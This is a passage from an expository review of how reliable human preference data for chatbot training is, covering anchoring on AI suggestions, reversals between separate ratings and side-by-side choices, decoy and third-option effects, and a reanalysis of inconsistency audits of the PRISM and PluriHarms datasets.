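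### Telling people that their choices train an AI

Annotators usually know that their answers will help to train a model. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game to test whether this knowledge changes behaviour. In the game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

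In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from other participants. The researchers told about half the people that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These people also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about the training in every round. The control group saw neither.

People who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $3 or less. The difference was about 0.36 between-person standard deviations, based on the reported test statistics. Offers of $4 or more showed no clear difference.

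A second experiment tested whether people training an AI refused low offers only to get better offers themselves later. One of its two training groups was told that the AI would face only other people. Both groups refused more low offers than a control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between them. Personal gain therefore can't be the whole explanation, though people may have hoped that others would do the same for them.

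Participants gave up little by refusing an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 could cost them at most 15 cents. The webcam picture also complicates the result, because people may act on principle more readily when reminded of being watched. A control group with the same picture and a different explanation would have shown whether the mention of training mattered by itself.

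*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People who had trained an AI continued to behave differently when they returned for another session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train one. The researchers attribute this to habit, but a wish to be consistent could also explain it.

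Three later experiments gave some people a selfish reason to accept low offers. The AI would learn how to respond to proposals that they or others made in a follow-up session, so a person who taught it to accept low offers could keep more later. Participants still refused unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) concludes that people relied more on intuition than deliberation. The choices alone are weak evidence for that, because someone who thought carefully and cared about fairness would also have refused.

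This counts as a framing effect if people thought they were deciding whether to take $3, because only the description changed. It doesn't if they saw each choice as a lesson for the AI, since they were then answering a different question.

Preference annotators face the same ambiguity. An annotator might want a blunt medical answer for themselves but choose a more cautious one because the model will talk to strangers. Developers may well want that judgement, but it doesn't show what the annotator would like to receive.

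Splitting money is very different from judging which response is more helpful, but the stated purpose of training a model closely matches that of preference collection. Existing preference datasets rarely include a comparable group who didn't know about the training, so they are little help in measuring how that knowledge affects choices. An experiment could show two groups the same pairs of responses and tell only one group that its choices would train a model.

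### Suggested answers and anchoring

To save time, some projects have an AI propose a label and ask annotators to check it. If the suggestion anchors annotators, their labels shift toward it, which is a form of assimilation. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied how people check such suggestions in a task with correct answers.

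The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so they could control the errors. The first three figures were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The results come from the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

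Some annotators had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type anything, and a fuller analysis found no clear difference. An interface for preference data could similarly make annotators more likely to accept a suggested winner if, for example, it asked for a written explanation only when they disagreed.

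Seeing three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start had no clear effect on later answers. Existing attitudes mattered more. In the group that had completed a survey about AI, annotators with more favourable views missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate annotators made no clear difference.

Annotators caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Anchoring may not be the reason for this last figure, because annotators who didn't understand the rules might have made the same mistakes unaided. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't measure anchoring.

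Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to evaluate job candidates for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of particular races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that choices showed little bias without recommendations. When the AI was severely biased, people followed its picks around 90% of the time.

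This is stronger evidence that suggestions change choices, although some people may have followed the AI because they thought it had information they lacked. Choosing between candidates is also more like choosing between responses than checking a figure is, because reasonable people can disagree about who is best. Annotators who see an AI judge's verdict before reading two responses could therefore plausibly become much more likely to agree with it, but the 90% figure isn't an estimate of the size of that effect.

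Suggestions can also make the resulting data look better than they are. Beck and colleagues note that researchers often judge such data by how well annotators agree, which can overstate quality if all the annotators saw the same suggestion. Suppose two annotators would each independently choose response A 60% of the time, and so agree on 52% of pairs. Now suppose an AI suggests A, and half the time each annotator accepts the suggestion without reading the responses. Each then chooses A 80% of the time, and agreement rises to 68%. If the AI suggests B instead, each chooses A only 30% of the time, so most choices favour B, but agreement still rises to 58%.

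Only one experiment in this group used pairs of chatbot responses. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people read two responses side by side and chose the better one. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the responses after the choice, so that the rejected one appeared to be the participant's pick. They were testing for choice blindness, the failure to notice that an option presented as one's own choice is not the one chosen. Even participants who described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards had not reported most of the swaps in their own trials.

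A response presented to people as their own choice acts much like a suggested answer, and they may be especially reluctant to question it. But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since some people who didn't identify a swap still gave reasons that matched the response they had really chosen. Ordinary preference collection also records choices without swapping them. The result matters most for projects that show annotators an earlier answer and ask them to confirm it, because some will confirm an answer they never gave.

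## Comparisons of separate ratings with side-by-side choices

Developers can ask annotators to rate responses one at a time or to choose between two on the same screen. Some convert ratings into pairs as if the formats were interchangeable, but the two can produce different preferences. Psychologists found around 1970 that people can choose one option over another and still value the rejected one more highly when they judge each by itself.

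### Preference reversals

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students 12 pairs of imaginary bets. They reported results for six pairs that had no bets in common. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

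Students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on it only 12% of the time. After choosing the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases, but after choosing the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet in only 6%. Carelessness could produce such a lopsided pattern only if students were choosing almost at random, but 65% of them never described a preference as slight. Reversals were less common but still lopsided (56% against 11%) when 14 other students played for real money.

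Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point. But the tasks differed both in the kind of answer people gave and in whether they saw the bets together.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) varied only whether people saw the options together. He asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY and to say what salary they would pay. Some students saw two candidates (joint evaluation) and others saw only one (separate evaluation). *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average salaries.

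| Candidate | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 KY programs written, grade average of 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 KY programs written, grade average of 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 lead for the experienced candidate in joint evaluation could be due to chance, but the $7,900 change in the gap between the candidates is far too large to be explained that way.

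Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but few could tell whether 70 programs was a lot. When they could compare 70 with another candidate's ten, they gave experience more weight.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this reverses a preference. Let h be one option's lead on the hard attribute and e the other option's lead on the easy one, both measured when people see the options together. Suppose the hard attribute keeps only a fraction k of its influence when people see each option alone. Then

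gap when seen together = h − e

gap when seen alone = kh − e

The preference reverses if the difference in grades is worth less than the difference in experience (e < h) but more than the part of that experience difference that counts when students see only one candidate (e > kh). If students who saw one candidate gave no weight to the number of programs (k = 0), the salaries imply that the difference in experience was worth $7,900 and the difference in grades $5,900.

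An annotator can easily tell that a single response is rude or ignores a word limit. A missing warning about a drug's side effects is harder to notice until another response includes it. Annotators will therefore probably give more weight to completeness when they compare responses side by side, and more weight to tone when they rate them separately. But a second response also draws attention to differences that may not matter, such as length.

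Hsee and colleagues argue that people find an attribute easier to judge alone when they know its average or its range. Showing annotators examples of poor and excellent responses should therefore make separate ratings agree more closely with side-by-side choices. Rating several responses in a row should have the same effect, because annotators remember the earlier ones. InstructGPT's annotators rated several responses to the same prompt before ranking them, so their ratings were only partly separate.

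Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says the experiments don't settle whether either format, separate ratings or side-by-side choices, is reliable. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, which is a reason to prefer separate ratings. But a missing warning can harm a user who doesn't notice it is missing, and side-by-side comparison is better for detecting that kind of fault.

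### Ratings and choices for the same chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two formats on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, one at a time. They also compared the same responses in 500 pairs, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers. They then turned the ratings into choices, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4.

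The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs when people judged them and 58% when GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI judge, did the same tasks. The paper's text swaps these two figures, as its tables show. The human results break down as follows.

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, a winner in the choices | 27.5% |
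| A winner in the ratings, tie in the choices | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Only about one pair in seven was a true reversal. Most of the other disagreements were ties in one format but not the other. Separate ratings tie whenever both responses get the same number, even if the annotator would have preferred one, whereas the tie option on the choice screen was marked "Use Sparingly".

Even the true reversals may have little to do with format, because 13 annotators gave the ratings and a different 13 made the choices. The two groups would have disagreed somewhat even if both had used the same format. The paper measures this disagreement for choices by comparing the verdict of three annotators with that of a fourth. The two verdicts agreed 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the choices agreed 63.1% of the time,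 so changing the format as well as the people apparently did not reduce agreement.

That comparison makes the two formats look somewhat more consistent with each other than they are, because the combined verdict of three people is steadier than one person's. If there are no ties and each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of three would agree with a fourth person on 61% of pairs and with another majority of three on 66%. A fair baseline would therefore probably be a few points above 62.7%. Format could account for the shortfall, but not for anything like 59%.

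Both agreement rates are also low. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and wins as the ratings and choices would have an agreement rate of about 56%. All the responses came from one model, so many pairs were probably similar in quality. Annotators also gave the two responses closer ratings in the pairs where the formats disagreed.

Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings with both responses on the screen. These disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Like Hsee's experiment, this test kept the scale the same and changed only what people saw together. But it had no second set of separate ratings to show how much disagreement would have occurred anyway.

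The annotators' explanations help show how format could matter. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of rules, and both responses broke some of them. When annotators rated each response alone, the first scored 4, 4 and 5, and the second scored 2, 1 and 2, with annotators listing the rules it had broken. In the side-by-side comparison, two of three annotators preferred the second, and one of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". Hsee's explanation predicts this pattern if broken rules are easy to spot in a single response and dullness is easier to notice beside something livelier. The researchers picked the example to illustrate a disagreement, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

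### Win rates that depended on the format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Annotators compared these picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and side-by-side choices. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate over picking a response at random.

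| How annotators judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choices | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on choices looked clearly better when annotators chose between responses, but not when they rated them separately. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four points. The 0.7-point difference in the second row could therefore easily be chance, and the 5.9-point difference in the first is only moderately certain.

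The pattern recurred with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different kind of reward model. It also recurred when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs so that both reward models could be trained the same way. In that test, the model trained on choices led 47.3% to 45% when the AI judge made choices, and trailed 42% to 46% when the judge gave ratings.

This is better evidence that format matters than the 59.4% figure, because random disagreement between annotators wouldn't favour whichever reward model was trained on the matching format. A developer who collects preference data and tests the finished model in the same format may therefore overestimate how much the model improved.

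### Later comparisons with lawyers and AI judges

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of the earlier study by having the same people use both formats. They recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose between two responses on some tasks and, on others, scored each response against a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points. The choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the rubric scores 54.2%, where chance would give 50%. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

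Length may explain much of the difference. The better responses tended to be longer, so the researchers produced 300 new pairs with the length order reversed. They estimate that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the choices would have matched the intended order about 56% of the time, much like the rubric scores. This correction may be too large, because careful legal work is often longer for good reasons, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. A rubric also differs from a single overall rating because it tells annotators what to look for.

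The difference between formats is larger for AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses that a judge had rejected to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing their content. This reversed about 35% of side-by-side choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

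Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scores are more reliable for tasks such as following instructions. But the scores may respond less to any difference between responses, relevant or not. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five AI judges 403 pairs in which only one response appropriately used what the chatbot knew about the user. Side-by-side choices were right 89.0% of the time. Separate scores on a five-point scale favoured the right response in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so they favoured the wrong one in about 1%. As in the human data from Bansal and colleagues, much of the difference between formats came from ties.

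### What a third option can do

When annotators see more than two responses, their preference between any two may depend on the others, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three such effects from research on consumer choice.

| Effect | Third response | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Similar to A but clearly worse | A gains on B |
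| Similarity | Similar to A and about as good | A loses ground to B |
| Compromise | Even shorter than A, so that A is in the middle | A gains on B |

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the standard test of the attraction effect in 1982. As *Instructed to Bias* (2023) explains, one group chooses between two options, and another chooses from the same two plus a decoy. The decoy is worse in every respect than one of the original options, but not the other. For example, television A might cost $300 and score 80 for quality, while B costs $200 and scores 60. A decoy that costs $320 and scores 75 is worse than A on both price and quality, but has better quality than B. The attraction effect occurs if adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose A.

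*Maximin Safety* (2015) cites reports of decoy effects for cameras, restaurants, health plans and political candidates, and even in honeybees and grey jays. These reports don't show how often attempts to produce the effect fail. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, had people make a single choice between lotteries that paid real money. When there were two options, 66% of 74 people chose the safer lottery, compared with 54% of 78 people when the researchers added a worse version of it. The drop could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the decoy raises the safer lottery's share by more than about four points.

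Other studies of lotteries have found the attraction effect, so one failure to find it doesn't refute it. The failure does mean that developers can't assume the effect will occur whenever a weak response appears beside a better one. In the television example, two numbers show that the decoy is worse. With chatbot responses, an annotator has to read both to judge which is worse, and another annotator may disagree, so any attraction effect is probably weaker.

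A third option can also draw choices away from the option it resembles. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested an AI model that picks from a list of labels. Adding a label similar to a wrong answer raised the odds of the model picking the right answer over that wrong one by about 10%. This is a similarity effect, and the test rejected the opposite, an attraction effect.

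*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) shows how a model could represent such effects. Each item has its own score, and every other item on the list can add to it. In the paper's example, *a* starts at 0.1 and *b* at 0.2. *b* adds 0.6 to *a*, and *a* adds nothing to *b*. If the third item is *c*, it adds 0.4 to *a* and 0.6 to *b*, so *a* wins by 1.1 to 0.8. If the third item is *d*, it adds nothing to *a* and 0.7 to *b*, so *b* wins by 0.9 to 0.7. A reward model that gives each response one fixed score can't represent both results.

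### Rankings broken into pairs

Third options matter most when annotators rank many responses at once (four to nine for InstructGPT) and developers then split the ranking into pairs. Each pair records that A beat B but omits the other responses the annotator saw.

One shift in a ranking can also change several pairs. If the presence of a weak copy moves a response from fifth place to second, that response beats three others it would otherwise have lost to, and the reward model receives three altered comparisons.

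Rankings also hide some inconsistency. An annotator who judges pairs separately might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a sign to developers that the choices are close or depend on what is being compared. A ranking can't contain such a cycle. When Tripathi and colleagues asked two AI judges to compare pairs separately, they found cycles in 7.6% and 10.8% of samples.

Attraction could favour a particular style. Suppose a language model writes seven similar plain answers to a prompt and one unusual answer. The best plain answer appears beside six slightly worse versions, while the unusual one has no similar, worse answer beside it. If this happened on many prompts, the reward model would favour plain answers more strongly than annotators do when they see only two answers.

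Asking annotators only for their favourite creates a different problem, because similar answers split the vote. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer plain answers and 40 prefer an unusual answer, B. If the list contains two equally good plain answers, A and A′, they might get 30 votes each. A developer who records each favourite as beating everything else on the list will have 40 records of B beating A and 30 of A beating B. In full rankings, the people who put A′ first would place A above B, so A would win by 60 to 40.

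A third response can still affect the result when annotators give full rankings, even if no annotator changes their mind. Suppose 55 annotators rank three responses in the order B, R, G, and 45 rank them R, G, B. B beats R by 55 to 45, but R beats G all 100 times, while B beats G only 55 times. R therefore wins 145 comparisons and B wins 110, so the Bradley-Terry model gives R the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation of RLHF. With two options, the trained model nearly always produced the majority's favourite. With a third option in the data, it nearly always produced the other of the original two. The reversal comes from how the Bradley-Terry model combines different people's preferences, not from a context effect in the annotators' judgements.

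The closest test of third-option effects with chatbot responses used AI judges. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of samples for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When C or D came first on the list, the figures rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The researchers didn't report how often the order changed when the judges ranked the same three responses twice, so some of these reversals may be random variation. The test also doesn't show whether attraction, similarity or something else caused the reversals.

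No published study seems to have tested whether changing a third response alters how human annotators order the other two. One group would rank responses A, B and C, and a second would rank A, B and D. A third group would rank the same responses as the first, to show how often the order of A and B differs between groups even when the responses don't change. Developers can avoid any such effect by showing responses two at a time, as Bansal and colleagues did, but comparing every pair of five responses takes ten judgements instead of one ranking.

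## Audits that compare an annotator's repeated judgements

Researchers can also look for unstable judgements in existing data by comparing the answers an annotator gave when judging the same material twice. If an annotator gives a response 90 points on one occasion and 20 on another, at least one of those ratings reflects something other than the response.

### Missing opinions and opinions formed on the spot

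The idea for these audits comes from political surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same questions on different occasions, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme possibility in 1995. People often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. For example, if a chatbot declines to say whether a celebrity is a good role model, an annotator may find the response balanced one day and evasive the next. Both reactions are real, so each rating carries some information, unlike a rating based on a non-attitude.

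The most direct evidence on choices between chatbot responses is the small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Because the "slightly better" choices were so unstable, the researchers later tested models using only the choices that people had first marked "much better".

Non-attitudes could explain that figure, but so could ordinary noise. If people had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64/2). So would people who leaned towards one response in every pair and chose it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Under the first explanation, nearly two-thirds of the choices carry no information, whereas under the second every choice is informative and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for the inconsistency. A third session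 wouldn't distinguish the two, because both predict the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs.

Repeated judgements appear more consistent in two other labelling tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. The second rating was always within one point of the first, although two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled the topics of news articles twice, and the two sets of labels had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.80.

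### Who judged what in PRISM and PluriHarms

The most complete audit of repeated judgements is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The audit uses two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

Broukhim and colleagues took their prompts from PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants wrote their own messages, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or on controversial topics. Up to four models responded to each opening message. Participants rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number.

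The conversation then continued with the model the participant had rated highest, which gave two responses to each later message. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a fine scale makes the task harder and adds noise to each person's ratings.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators imagined that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, and rated how harmful that would be. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Each annotator saw the prompts in a different random order. The dataset contains judgements of prompts rather than responses, so it isn't a preference dataset.

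A language model wrote most of these prompts by producing 11 variants of each existing prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful. The final set could include two variants of the same original, so two PluriHarms prompts on one subject may differ in harm by design.

### How often similar items received different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two texts were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They paired similar items rated by the same annotator, using a similarity threshold of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

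| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with inconsistent ratings | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In the PRISM column, only a fifth of all pairs were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs. These figures can both be true because annotators with many pairs dominate the overall rate but count only once in the median. Suppose one annotator has 80 similar pairs and is inconsistent on eight of them, while four others have five pairs each and are inconsistent on three each. Together they are inconsistent on 20 of 100 pairs, but the median annotator's rate is 60%.

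But the two PRISM figures more likely come from different sets of pairs. An appendix to the paper reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold of 0.9, instead of 683. Of these 43,933 pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. The appendix also mentions an earlier draft in which only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure describes the smaller set, the median annotator in it had no inconsistent pairs.

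The average gap between paired ratings, which the paper reports as 23.7 points for PRISM, supports this explanation. If that were the average for all 683 pairs, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 63 points on average, but the 44 of them that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differed by 35.

The larger set is poor evidence that people contradict themselves, because it seems to match prompts without requiring the responses to match. PRISM participants usually rated two to four responses to every message they wrote, and the task asked them to give different responses different scores. PRISM contains roughly 60,000 pairs of responses to the same message, more than enough to fill the larger set.

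This would also explain why the inconsistency rate in the larger set stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.6 or 1. If these were repeated judgements of the same thing, closer matches should have received more similar ratings.

The 19.9% rate in the smaller set is more informative, but it has a similar problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, annotators may have noticed a real difference between the responses.

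A 19.9% rate could also arise among annotators who do have opinions. Random error with a standard deviation of about eight points in each rating would produce it, and that is modest for a slider without numbers. But such error would almost never produce a gap of 50 points or more, so the extreme cases need another explanation.

### The 44 cases of identical content

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were the same, but the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it to a category.

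| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the response | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

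The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to pairs chosen because their ratings differed. The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but estimating how often they happen would also require the number of identical pairs that received similar ratings, which the paper doesn't give.

The categories also depend on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgement. When classifying each case, they considered, among other things, the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they treat this as support for their categories. But they had already decided that greetings give people no basis for a preference, so the result largely follows from the method. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that they can't tell from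 ratings what someone was thinking.

Some of the 44 cases may be judgements made at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and a model can produce the same text twice. In one case, a participant thanked the chatbot for its "very helpful advice" and rated two identical responses, which mentioned investing, 100 and 50. In another, a participant asked during a conversation about slavery whether the chatbot wanted to change the topic. People seldom type such messages in two separate conversations, so the identical responses in these cases probably appeared on the same screen.

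Someone who sees two identical responses together may assume that one must be rated higher, or may rate one carefully and hardly touch the other slider. The gap in scores would then come from the layout rather than from a missing or changing opinion. PRISM records which message each response answered, so researchers could check how many of the 44 pairs appeared together.

### Prompts that were meant to be equivalent

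No annotator rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so the audit relies on seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that the prompts were equivalent in three pairs and that one was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. For equivalent prompts, a gap of more than 30 points between an annotator's two ratings counts as strongly inconsistent. For the other pairs, the ratings count as strongly inconsistent if the annotator rated the prompt the researcher considered less harmful as the more harmful one, by more than 15 points.

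| Subject of the two prompts | Expected ratings | Average ratings | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First higher | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| A school's records on its pupils | Second higher | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
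| Cruelty to a cat | Second higher | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second higher | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

In 16.7% of the comparisons across the three equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as evidence of constructed preferences, in which the wording changes what people think about.

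That would be a framing effect if the prompts were equivalent. In the reactor pair, one prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator could reasonably see the first as sabotage and the second as reckless operation. The ratings of this pair differed by 15 points on average, which means many annotators responded to the difference between the prompts in the same way.

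The two prompts about the app had almost the same average rating, yet more than a fifth of annotators rated them over 30 points apart. Their differences must have gone in both directions and cancelled out. Random error can produce that pattern, and so can disagreement about what the wording implies, but a consistent preference for one wording can't. One prompt contains the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other contains "detailed steps", so annotators could have disagreed about what each implied.

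The audit could have measured how much the wording mattered only if some annotators had rated an identical prompt twice. If 10% of those pairs of ratings had also differed by more than 30 points, wording would account for less than half of the 16.7%.

The headline figure of 240 inconsistent PluriHarms pairs is harder still to interpret, because it includes all seven subjects. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 an annotator rated the more harmful prompt at least 16 points higher, as the researchers expected. For instance, one prompt about school records asked how the school handles grades, and the other asked what personal details it holds. An annotator who rated the second prompt 20 points higher was paying attention, but the pair still counts as inconsistent.

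### Are consistent annotators harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency biases the overall ratings as well as adding noise. They sorted PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

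The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. Annotators with a higher average ratio gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. The less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so developers couldn't use them to screen people in advance.

The ratio measures how much an annotator's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme. Despite its name, it doesn't compare repeated judgements. Someone who gives 10 points to a harmless question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will have a high ratio for that theme, although both ratings are sensible.

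The limits of the scale could also produce a link between low ratios and harsh ratings. If an annotator rates most prompts on a theme near 100, those ratings have little room to vary. Dividing by the variance of the same person's other ratings only partly corrects for this, because those include ratings of milder prompts, which aren't near the limit.

Suppose the prompts in a dataset deserve ratings of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five that deserve 60 or more make up one theme. A careful annotator gives those ratings. A second annotator is equally careful but harsher, and rates every prompt 30 points higher, capped at 100.

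| Annotator | Average rating | Variance within the theme | Variance across all prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Harsher by 30 points | 75 | 16 | 625 | 0.03 |

The harsher annotator looks far more consistent, although neither makes any random errors. For a theme with prompts that deserve 0 to 40, the harsher annotator's ratio would instead be higher, at 0.32. The limit at 100 could therefore explain the correlation only if enough themes are near the top of the scale. PluriHarms consists mainly of prompts of intermediate harm, so it may not have enough of them. Researchers could test this by calculating the correlation separately for mild and severe themes.

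Carelessness is another possibility. Someone who moves the slider at random will have an average rating near 50 and a ratio near 1. If attentive annotators average above 50, careless ones will seem lenient even though they have no lenient opinions.

To measure the practical effect, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. They compared samples from all annotators with samples from just the more consistent half or just the less consistent half. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts for the more consistent half and 11 for the less consistent half. The published figure appears to add the two, which total 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half flipped 17 prompts,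 or 11.3%.

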